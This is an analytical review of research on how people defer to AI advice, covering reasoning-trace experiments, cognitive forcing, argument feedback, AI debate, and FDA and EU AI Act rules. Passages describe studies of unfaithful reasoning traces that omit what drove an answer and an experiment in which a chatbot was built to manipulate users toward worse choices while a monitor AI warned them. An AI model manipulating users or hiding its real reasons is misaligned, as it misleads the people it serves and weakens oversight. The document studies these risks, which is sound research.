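People in every group agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked, and their decisions became more accurate, but both changes were smaller among those who saw the AI's reasoning. The phrase "crowds out" in the paper's title slightly overstates this effect, because even people who saw three paragraphs of reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit. Chen and colleagues also describe agreement as trust, but it measures behaviour and includes cases where people had already reached the AI's answer on their own.

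### Did people end up less accurate?

A smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean a lower final score. If the reasoning made people more accurate in the first half, they had less room to improve in the second. Chen and colleagues do report modest improvements when people and the AI had the same information.

The agreement rates limit how much of the difference this can explain, because each extra agreement with the AI can add at most one correct decision. In the first half, people who saw one paragraph of reasoning agreed with the AI 1.3 percentage points more often than people who saw none. Their accuracy in that half can't have been more than 1.3 points higher unless they also rejected more of the AI's wrong recommendations. Their later gain was 2.0 points smaller, so they would have finished at least 0.7 points less accurate. By the same calculation, people who saw three paragraphs would have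 started at most 2.0 points more accurate, and they gained 3.2 points less, so they would have finished at least 1.2 points less accurate.

The reasoning probably lowered final accuracy, but the loss would have disappeared if the reasoning had led people in the first half to reject one more wrong recommendation in every 160 decisions. Sampling error could hide or create a difference of that size. The evidence that people used their private knowledge less is stronger than the evidence that their final decisions were less accurate.

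### Why the reasoning may have persuaded people

In one example from the experiment, a candidate was rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI cited a "clear case" in which the employer had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. This was true, but the employer had also hired someone with the better education and even less experience, which suggests that something else was influencing its decisions. Participants in the second half knew that this other factor was personality. They had seen the personality ratings of all ten past candidates and could have checked whether the rejected one was a poor fit. The AI's reason was accurate and sounded relevant, but relying on it meant ignoring the personality ratings, which the AI didn't have.

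People saw a one-paragraph summary of Gemini's reasoning trace instead of the raw trace. The researchers had a language model write the summary in the first person, as if it were working the problem out, giving three reasons that supported Gemini's decision and ending with a clear decision. Chen and colleagues argue that real traces naturally contain inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might help users notice errors, but the instructions for the summary would have removed most of these. The results therefore apply better to the tidy summaries that many chatbots display than to full traces.

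Three paragraphs of reasoning had no more effect on agreement than one, whereas longer explanations made people more confident in the earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But in the published example, the longer version began with the same paragraph as the shorter one, and the text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read. Some participants may have read only the beginning, or nothing at all. If so, they were influenced by the presence of the reasoning rather than its content. A trace that only restated the candidate's ratings would have helped to separate these two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

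Chen and colleagues also cite work by Lane and colleagues (2024) on screening early-stage innovations, in which a language model's after-the-fact justifications hindered human oversight. Those justifications are closer to ordinary explanations than to reasoning traces, so the problem may not be limited to text that looks like thinking.

### Does a trace make a model look like a mind?

Lack and colleagues think the appearance of thinking matters indirectly. A reasoning trace often reads like a person working through a problem ("First, I identify the relevant variables"), so readers start to describe the model as thinking, and it begins to seem able to make a judgement for them.

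The impression that a model can think is not by itself a reason to defer to it. Other people can think too, but few of them are qualified to calculate a drug dose. According to Lack and colleagues, people defer to a model when they also believe it knows better than they do. They call the humanlike impression "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference, meaning that it makes handing over a judgement conceivable, but people do it because they think the model is superior. Language models can seem superior in two ways at once, because they share the machine's reputation for objectivity and appear to understand like a person.

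The humanlike impression can also make people expect too much of a model outside the task it does well. A person who is good at one intellectual task often has abilities that help with related ones, but a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans may fail to detect rarer diseases.

The paper argues this but offers no new data. People also defer to machines that don't resemble minds, as Skitka's students did when they watched gauges with an aid they underrated. Lack and colleagues could reply that their argument is about complex judgements, which watching gauges doesn't require.

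The hiring experiment is harder to reconcile with their account. Once participants knew that the AI lacked the most important rating, they had less reason to think it superior, but its reasoning did not become less influential. One paragraph of reasoning reduced the share of decisions in which people disagreed with the AI by about 12% in the first half and 18% in the second, and three paragraphs reduced it by about 18% and 19%. Perhaps people still thought the AI was better at weighing education and experience, and forgot how much the missing rating mattered. The researchers asked about trust in AI only before the task, so there is no way to tell.

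Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models for reasons for their outputs and should base their trust on evidence of how well a system performs. They compare AI with drugs, which doctors can prescribe without fully understanding the mechanism because trials have shown that the drugs work. This is a good argument about whether to use a system at all, but it is less helpful to a manager who has to decide whether a particular verdict is wrong. Their advice would also rule out reasons that people can easily check, which have sometimes helped them catch errors.

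### Why a trace may not be faithful

People would have better reason to take a trace seriously if it showed what produced the answer. Developers train models to write intermediate steps mainly because this improves the final answer. The steps let the model do more computation, and each one influences the text that follows. A trace therefore affects the answer, but it doesn't necessarily include everything else that did. Lack and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Anthropic and by Chua and Evans as evidence that traces don't always represent how a model reached its output.

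Researchers can test a trace by changing a detail in the question and checking whether the trace mentions the change. Suppose the screening software recommends a candidate, but rejects her when someone adds a note that a senior manager dislikes her. If the trace cites her employment gaps and never mentions the note, it has left out what changed the decision.

Users often don't see the trace itself. A smaller model may summarise it, or the interface may show only labels such as "analysing" or "evaluating". A summary of a faithful trace can still mislead if it keeps the points that support the answer and drops the doubts, as the instructions in the hiring experiment required.

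Checking an explanation against the model's outputs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the software rejects people from certain postcodes, and nearly everyone who applies from those postcodes has gaps in employment. An explanation based on gaps will then predict the software's decisions almost perfectly, even though the software doesn't use gaps at all. The mistake will show up only when someone from one of those postcodes applies without gaps, or someone from elsewhere applies with them.

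A faithful explanation helps a manager understand how the software works, but it wouldn't stop her from deferring too much. An explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and Lack and colleagues know of no evidence that such an explanation makes people reject the answer. The AI in the hiring experiment based its recommendations only on education and experience, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would have omitted personality fit, and people could still have given that explanation too much weight.

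### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure the opposing effects of transparency in one experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. People answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was right only half the time.

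Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible they considered it for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues expected responsibility to matter because people are less careful when they feel a decision isn't theirs. A manager who can see how the software reached a result may come to think of that result as the software's decision, and check it less.

The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches, in which someone abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The result has the same form as the *a* + *bc* model from the beginning, with an extra path for responsibility and with harmful switches in place of scrutiny:

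−0.255 + (0.796 × 0.265) + (0.664 × 0.327) = 0.173

The first number is the direct relationship between perceived transparency and harmful switches. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. The first product is the path through trust in the AI's competence, and the second product is the path through responsibility. Both paths are associated with more harmful switches, and together they outweigh the direct benefit.

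This fits the idea that transparency can create too much authority, but most of the evidence is correlational. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. Seeing them slightly raised perceived transparency and had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches, which could be due to chance. The rest of the calculation uses ratings people gave after the task, and those who had followed the AI may have rated it as clear and competent partly because they had followed it.

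The protective direct effect is also fragile. People who found the AI transparent also tended to find it competent (a correlation of 0.77), so the two opinions are hard to separate. Before statistical adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often. The relationship turned negative only after the researchers held trust and responsibility constant. The study is better evidence that people who think highly of an AI adopt its errors than that explanations raise their opinion of it.

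The advice did more harm than good. On average, participants abandoned a right answer about once in the 12 tasks and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times.

### Explanations that reduce deference

Some explanations make people trust an AI less. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. Shorter explanations of why the program had chosen one action over another led to more trust than the full ones. The researchers suspect the full explanations were too long or complex. They also cite an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them things they already knew.

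An explanation that makes little sense to people can also lower their opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations of its decisions. When the explanations were weak and hard to relate to human reasoning, people significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of how accurate it had been during use.

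These results are evidence against a general rule that transparency increases authority. But they don't show that transparency helps people judge a system correctly, since people lost trust in systems that deserved it. Whether their trust rose or fell, people seem to have judged the AI partly by how good its explanation looked. If so, people will defer too little to systems whose explanations are tangled or strange, and too much to those whose explanations are smooth and sensible. Language models usually write smooth and sensible text, so people are more likely to defer to them too much than too little, although the Eurovision experiment shows that a plausible explanation can also fail to persuade.

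### Varying explanation and authority together

Researchers have to vary both explanations and claims to authority in the same experiment to learn whether explanations make an authoritative AI more convincing or give people a way to question it. Few have done so. The nutrition app combined an explanation with a claim to authority, so its results can't be used to separate their effects.

A master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Roos, 2025), came closer. Roos asked 163 people to make decisions such as valuing a house or choosing a job candidate. One group had no AI. Three received an ordinary recommendation, each with a different level of explanation (none, short or detailed). The fifth received a strongly worded recommendation. Explanations varied only among the ordinary recommendations, so the thesis can't show how an explanation changes the effect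 of a strongly worded one.

Appropriate reliance did not differ significantly between the five groups (*p* = 0.098), though one of those groups had no AI to rely on. People who found the advice more trustworthy relied on it less appropriately, by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. But Roos designed the scenarios to trigger biases, and if much of the advice was wrong, people who trusted it were bound to do worse.

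The thesis also concludes that automation bias and algorithm aversion largely explain who relied on the AI appropriately. That is close to true by definition, because Roos recorded automation bias when someone accepted wrong advice and algorithm aversion when someone rejected correct advice. The thesis's sample of 30 to 35 people per group was also probably too small to detect an effect the size of the four-point rise in agreement in the hiring experiment, which had about 250 per group.

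## Which interface designs get people to reason for themselves?

A hiring manager can accept a software recommendation without reading the explanation that comes with it. Designers who want her to think for herself have therefore tried changing what she has to do before she decides. They could require her to give her own verdict first, wait, or answer a question, or they could show her the evidence without a recommendation.

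Under the cost-benefit account, a design can lower the AI's perceived authority, make its advice easier to verify, or require more effort from users, whether or not they think it worthwhile.

Any of these changes could lead her to reject more wrong advice, but that alone wouldn't show that she had reasoned for herself. She may have become more suspicious of all advice, right or wrong. If a second AI warns her about the first, she may just be obeying the second.

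### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is the use of interface features that make people think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a planned pause can interrupt a doctor's first impression of a case. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea online with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement that would taste similar but contain less. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained its suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

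The experiment included three kinds of forcing:

- **Update:** people gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without AI. One version of the immediate display also showed the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure.

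| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing helped people resist the AI's errors, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who saw no suggestions. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

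Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the rest. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

However, people did become more selective with forcing. They followed wrong advice 16 points less often, but right advice only about 5 points less often. By this rough estimate, *d′* rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. That improvement would be useful in jobs where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

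The task made it fairly easy to benefit from a moment's thought, because the AI had missed something in the photograph, such as a portion of rice, that anyone could see by looking again. Waiting 30 seconds before seeing a verdict would probably help a hiring manager less, because a CV doesn't show how the candidate will perform.

### What forcing costs, and who gains

A 30-second wait for each of forty applications adds 20 minutes to the manager's work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the decisions where it is likely to help most. Suppose the software is wrong about eight of the forty candidates, and five of those errors are among its ten lowest-confidence verdicts. Imposing the wait on only those ten would take five minutes and cover more than half of the errors. This approach depends on the software's confidence being lower when it is wrong.

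Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how well people like it. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64). Average ratings for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78) were lower for the forcing designs, but these differences could be due to chance.

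The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. But someone who distrusts an AI will override it more often under any design, so this correlation doesn't show that forcing made people dislike the system. Buçinca does say, in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that participants disliked the interventions. Another expert quoted in the article expects users of consumer products to abandon systems that demand mental effort, but thinks professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to accept them.

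Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people above the median, cognitive forcing cut the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, the share fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole decision right from 2% to 11% among people above the median and from 3% to 6% among the rest.

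Buçinca and colleagues may be right that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else, but the evidence is thin. They tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other, and both groups got clearly better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The people who enjoyed thinking also had more room to improve, because they had followed more of the AI's errors to begin with, while the others had more often made a different mistake of their own.

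People who enjoyed thinking gained most clearly from the forcing designs, but they were also the only group that trusted and liked them less.

### Where forcing has not helped

In a later experiment, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions on 373 people who made decisions about mental health emergencies with a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three reduced how much the AI's bias affected people's judgements of violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

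This may be because the error was a bias, which people can detect only by comparing many cases. A pause or a first answer makes them think harder about one case at a time. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment on the same subject, participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers varied the race and religion of the man in crisis at random. If an AI recommends the police more often for Black men, each recommendation may still look reasonable on its own. A user who shares the bias may also think for longer and reach the same conclusion.

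Requiring more effort from people didn't clearly help in chatbot conversations either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example by steering them towards a worse hotel. For some participants, a separate AI monitored the conversation and used a cartoon dog to warn them when it detected manipulation. People with no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, and people warned at the time followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to the warnings followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to tell whether the written response weakened the warnings or made no difference, but there is no sign that it strengthened them.

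*Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which cognitive forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts. A manager who has to click through the same pause forty times may learn to click without thinking.

Some of the experiments described earlier included a form of forcing. Participants in the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues gave their own answer first, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave advice only when asked, but the AI still swayed people in both. So advice can still persuade people who have to answer first or ask for it.

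Attempts to reduce diagnostic errors in medicine also had mixed results before AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

### Feedback on arguments

The designs discussed so far change when or how people see the AI's verdict. The Wearable Reasoner, a prototype from the MIT Media Lab, instead tells the user whether someone else's argument comes with evidence, without giving a verdict on the question itself.

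*Trust Me, I'm an AI* describes a pair of glasses with a microphone and speakers. The glasses connect to a phone, which turns speech into text and sends it to a program that checks whether the speaker gave supporting evidence. The user then hears the result. If a colleague told a manager wearing the glasses that the firm should stop hiring people with employment gaps "because they never stay", the device would check whether the colleague had offered evidence and leave the manager to decide whether the colleague was right.

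In an experiment reported in the MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* (Danry and colleagues, 2020), people heard arguments on socially divisive issues and received feedback, some with an explanation and some without. They rated how far they agreed with each argument, how reasonable it was, and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed the claim. When the feedback was explained, people found claims with evidence more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. The project page does not give the number of participants.

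Danry and colleagues describe this as enhanced rationality, but participants would give the same ratings if they deferred to the glasses instead of the speaker. A participant could ignore the argument, hear from the glasses that it has evidence, and rate it as more reasonable because she thinks a reasonable person would.

The reported effect was for explained feedback, which is some evidence against this reading. If people were just following labels, a label without an explanation should have been enough. But explanations can also make a system seem more competent, as the empty ones in the nutrition app did, so people may only have been more willing to follow the explained feedback. In interviews, participants said they had reflected on the arguments and were glad of a second opinion, which fits either interpretation.

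Another problem with the measures is that the device checks only whether a claim comes with evidence. That evidence may be bad, and a claim without any may still be true. If the colleague adds that his cousin once hired someone who left after a month, he has offered some evidence. The manager might fairly rate his argument as slightly more reasonable, but would be wrong to agree with his conclusion much more than before, because agreement should depend on how strong the evidence is.

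Researchers could test whether people are reasoning or just complying by having the device mislabel some arguments. People who follow the labels would rate unsupported claims as reasonable whenever the device labeled them that way, while people who use the feedback as a prompt to listen would notice the missing evidence. Researchers could also take the glasses away and see whether people still distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones.

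In an experiment with 34 people, a team that included Maes and Nanayakkara (2026) simulated a wearable fact-checker that gives the user a gentle physical nudge when someone makes a doubtful claim. People became better at telling true claims from false ones. They also did more checking of their own, which suggests they weren't just obeying the nudge. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that the same research found incorrect nudges can turn people away from accurate content.

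The experiment's own warnings may have worked partly through compliance. People who received them followed fewer manipulative recommendations, but were no better at spotting the manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged any manipulative message. Those who were warned may have had doubts that they didn't report, or they may have just followed the warnings.

### Questions and likely mistakes

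An AI can also phrase its feedback as a question. It might ask the manager, "If some people with employment gaps leave early, does it follow that this candidate will?" instead of saying that the argument is flawed because its conclusion doesn't follow. Danry and colleagues tested this approach in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, people who saw the AI's assessments phrased as questions judged arguments better than people who saw ordinary explanations or no feedback.

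A question from the AI could help because it withholds the answer, so the user can't copy it, and directs her to the step she needs to check, which makes checking quicker. But the AI still chooses where she looks, so a manager who answers a question about employment gaps may never consider that the vendor trained the software on salespeople.

A question can also contain a false claim. If the software asks, "Does it matter that she has never used the accounting package?", the manager may consider how important the package is and take for granted that the candidate hasn't used it. The manager may examine that claim less carefully than if the software had stated it outright. Testing questions from an AI that is often wrong would show how well they protect people from accepting its errors.

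*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests explanations that also start from the user's own thinking. They contrast the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given, rather than only giving reasons for the AI's answer. Compared with ordinary explanations, they improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. A gain in skill is better evidence of reasoning than agreement with the AI is, because people can agree without learning anything. But the method needs a good guess about what the user would have thought. If the software explains to the manager why employment gaps matter less than she thinks, when she had given them no weight, it corrects a mistake she didn't make.

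### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) proposes a larger change called evaluative AI, in which the user comes up with the possible answers, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one and explains the trade-offs. If the manager were considering both interviewing and rejecting the candidate, the software would list her qualifications and a good reference on one side and her missing experience on the other, and the manager would decide. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) explains that Miller objects to systems that "recommend and defend", meaning that they give a recommendation and then reasons for it.

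When an AI presents evidence for and against possible answers instead of choosing one, users should see it as less of an authority. They should also find counter-evidence more easily, since ordinary explanations leave them to look for it alone. But they have to weigh the evidence themselves every time, even on questions where the AI is much better at it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested something close to this. They had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People gave a first answer, received help from an AI and answered again. The AI played one of three roles:

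- The **recommender** gave its answer and highlighted the words that counted for and against it.
- The **analyzer** highlighted the words for and against every category, and marked the two it considered most likely.
- The **devil's advocate** highlighted words that counted against the person's first answer, even when the AI agreed with that answer, and suggested an alternative.

People could sort about 80% of the items correctly on their own. Half of the groups worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and the other half with one that was right 65% of the time. The researchers told each group which AI it had.

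With the better AI, people who got a recommendation were more accurate than either other group and were less likely to miss the AI's correct advice. With the worse AI, people were less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI when it acted as an analyzer or devil's advocate than when it gave a recommendation. The analyzer group also had the highest final accuracy, but it was significantly more accurate only than the devil's advocate group, not the recommendation group.

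These results could occur without anyone reasoning better. A recommendation influences people more than highlighted words do, which helps when the AI is better than the person and hurts when it is worse. Designers could get much the same benefit by giving recommendations from the 90% system and switching off the 65% one.

The test also put Miller's idea at some disadvantage. Highlighted words give a reader no new information, whereas a system that searched a candidate's file for counter-evidence might. And the analyzer marked two of the three answers as likely, which was still a partial recommendation.

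The devil's advocate objected to every first answer, so an objection alone didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong, and people had to judge the objection by its content. With both AIs, people who faced this constant criticism missed correct advice more often.

Evidence without a recommendation may also help some people more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites work in which people high in need for cognition benefited more than others from explanations without a recommendation, and argues for adapting support to the person.

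### Partial explanations

A designer can also leave part of the work to the user. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers hoped that people who had to complete an explanation would think about it more.

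People who saw partial explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, and people who saw full explanations followed the fewest. This counts against the idea that effort itself protects people, and supports the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations work by making errors easier to find. Suppose the AI claims that a route with four legs is 14 kilometres long. If it lists all four lengths, the user can check the total by adding them up. If it lists only two, she has to measure the others herself, and the mistake may be in one of those.

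These explanations were partial but came with complete answers, which people could still copy. An AI could instead withhold the end of the solution, for example by giving the first two legs of the route and letting the user find the rest. The user would have to do some work to get any answer, but might also build on a wrong start without checking it.

Partial explanations may still be worth using when the aim is to help people learn. A new manager might benefit from working out the second half of an assessment herself, even if a complete one would have prevented more mistakes that day.

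### Two AIs on opposite sides

In a debate, one AI argues that a manager should interview a job candidate, another argues that the manager shouldn't, and the manager decides which has the better case. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose similar interfaces, in which groups of AIs show users where they disagree instead of merging their views into one answer. The researchers expect the conflict to make people analyse the question, but the paper is theoretical and includes no experiment testing this.

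In a debate between two AIs, the user has no single voice to defer to. A debate could also make checking easier, because each AI has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. The manager might not notice that a reference is five years old, but the opposing AI could point it out.

However, debate also gives the manager a case against every right answer. Suppose one AI is right about 80% of candidates. If the manager accepts 90% of its right verdicts after hearing the other side and rejects half of its wrong ones, she is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time. If the opposing AI is a little more persuasive and she accepts only 85% of the right verdicts, her accuracy falls to 78%, and she would have done better to follow the first AI without a debate. So debate helps only if true claims are easier than false ones to defend to someone who doesn't know the answer.

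The debaters also need to have different information or make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues warn against "pseudo-debates" between models that are too similar. If both AIs learned from the same past hiring decisions, they may argue at length about employment gaps and never question whether gaps predict anything. The manager would then read two opposing arguments without seeing the objection she needed.

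### The designs compared

Few of these experiments measured perceived authority or the effort verification takes, so the entries on those two are mostly predictions of each design's effects.

| Design | Perceived authority | Verification cost | User's effort | Time and acceptance | Good advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Little changed, judging by ratings of trust | Unchanged | Higher | 30 seconds per decision in the waiting version; people found it more complex | About 5 points in the meal experiment |
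| Feedback on arguments | Lower for the speaker, perhaps higher for the device | Lower for whether there is evidence, unchanged for how good it is | Slightly higher | A short interruption; users welcomed a second opinion | Possible if the device is wrong |
| Questions | Lower, since the AI gives no verdict | Lower if the question points to the flaw | Higher | Time to answer each question | Possible if the question misleads |
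| Evidence for and against, no recommendation | Lower | Lower for finding counter-evidence | Higher | More to read; people had a better experience with recommendations from the 90% AI, and with the analyzer from the 65% AI | More than with a recommendation when the AI was 90% accurate |
| Devil's advocate | Lower | Lower if the objection is sound | Higher | An objection to every answer | More, with both the better and the worse AI |
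| Partial explanation | Probably unchanged | Lower than with no explanation, higher than with a full one | Higher | Time to complete the explanation | Possible if people can't complete it |
| Debate between two AIs | Lower | Lower if the debaters expose each other's errors | Higher | Two arguments to read for each decision | Every right answer that the other side argues the user out of |

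## Do trained professionals judge AI advice as well as the rules assume?

Regulators' rules on AI advice mostly aim to let professionals see what a recommendation is based on, so that they can use their own judgement. They rarely require forced waits, questions or debates. Most participants in the experiments described so far had no training in the task, so their mistakes don't show whether it is reasonable to rely on professionals' judgement in this way. A radiologist, for example, may notice flaws in advice about an X-ray that a layperson would miss.

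### The US rule on clinical software

The clearest example is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States. Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a device, and its maker may then need the agency's permission to sell it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria:

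1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the decision to her.
4. It aims to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data about the current patient. The agency warns against information overload and says some developers may need to test their design with users.

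The agency cites automation bias as a reason for reading the criterion this way. It argues that the bias gets worse in urgent situations because doctors have no time to consider other information, so it doesn't exempt software meant for time-critical decisions. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

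The current version of the FDA's clinical decision support guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that the FDA issued the 6 January revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington says the revision moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth but left unclear which decisions are time-critical.

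A maker can meet the fourth criterion by designing the software to let doctors check its recommendations, even if few doctors catch the errors.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more professions and classifies hiring software as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system, such as the hiring manager's employer. Article 14 requires human oversight and calls for overseers to be made aware of automation bias. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

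The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law known as the Omnibus. They will apply from December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision and helps a rejected candidate contest it. Article 13 is closer to the FDA's fourth criterion, since both depend on professionals judging a system's advice by what they can see of the system. Article 14 also depends on people resisting automation bias better once they know about it. Experiments with clinicians have tested both ideas, at least in part.

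### Advice labelled as human or AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case description and diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

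Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but the label didn't significantly affect how accurately they diagnosed the X-rays. It had no significant effect on the other doctors' ratings or diagnoses. Like Skitka's students, the radiologists had a low opinion of the AI but were still misled by its errors.

Radiologists and the other doctors both diagnosed far fewer cases correctly when the advice was wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% diagnosed both correctly. That works out to a wrong diagnosis in about 50% of these cases for radiologists and about 62% for the other doctors.

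Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but these doctors may not be more easily misled than others. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, a quarter would get both wrong by luck, which is close to the 28% observed. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted which doctors got both wrong.

Every doctor received advice on every case, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone. One encouraging result was that doctors were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong. An interface that prompted them to act on that doubt might have prevented some errors.

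Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described a more careful routine. They called AI a "second opinion", and several said that they examine the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI and then look at the X-ray again. This resembles the cognitive forcing design in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues received the advice together with the X-ray, so the experiment's results and the interviews may both be accurate, provided radiologists keep to this routine when they are busy.

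### Does experience help?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
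|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The AI was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as they would have by copying its answers. Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be correct.

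The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. After seeing them, someone with no prior opinion of the system could reasonably have put its accuracy at about 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to real systems. And since the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, nobody knows how they would have rated these images without AI, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

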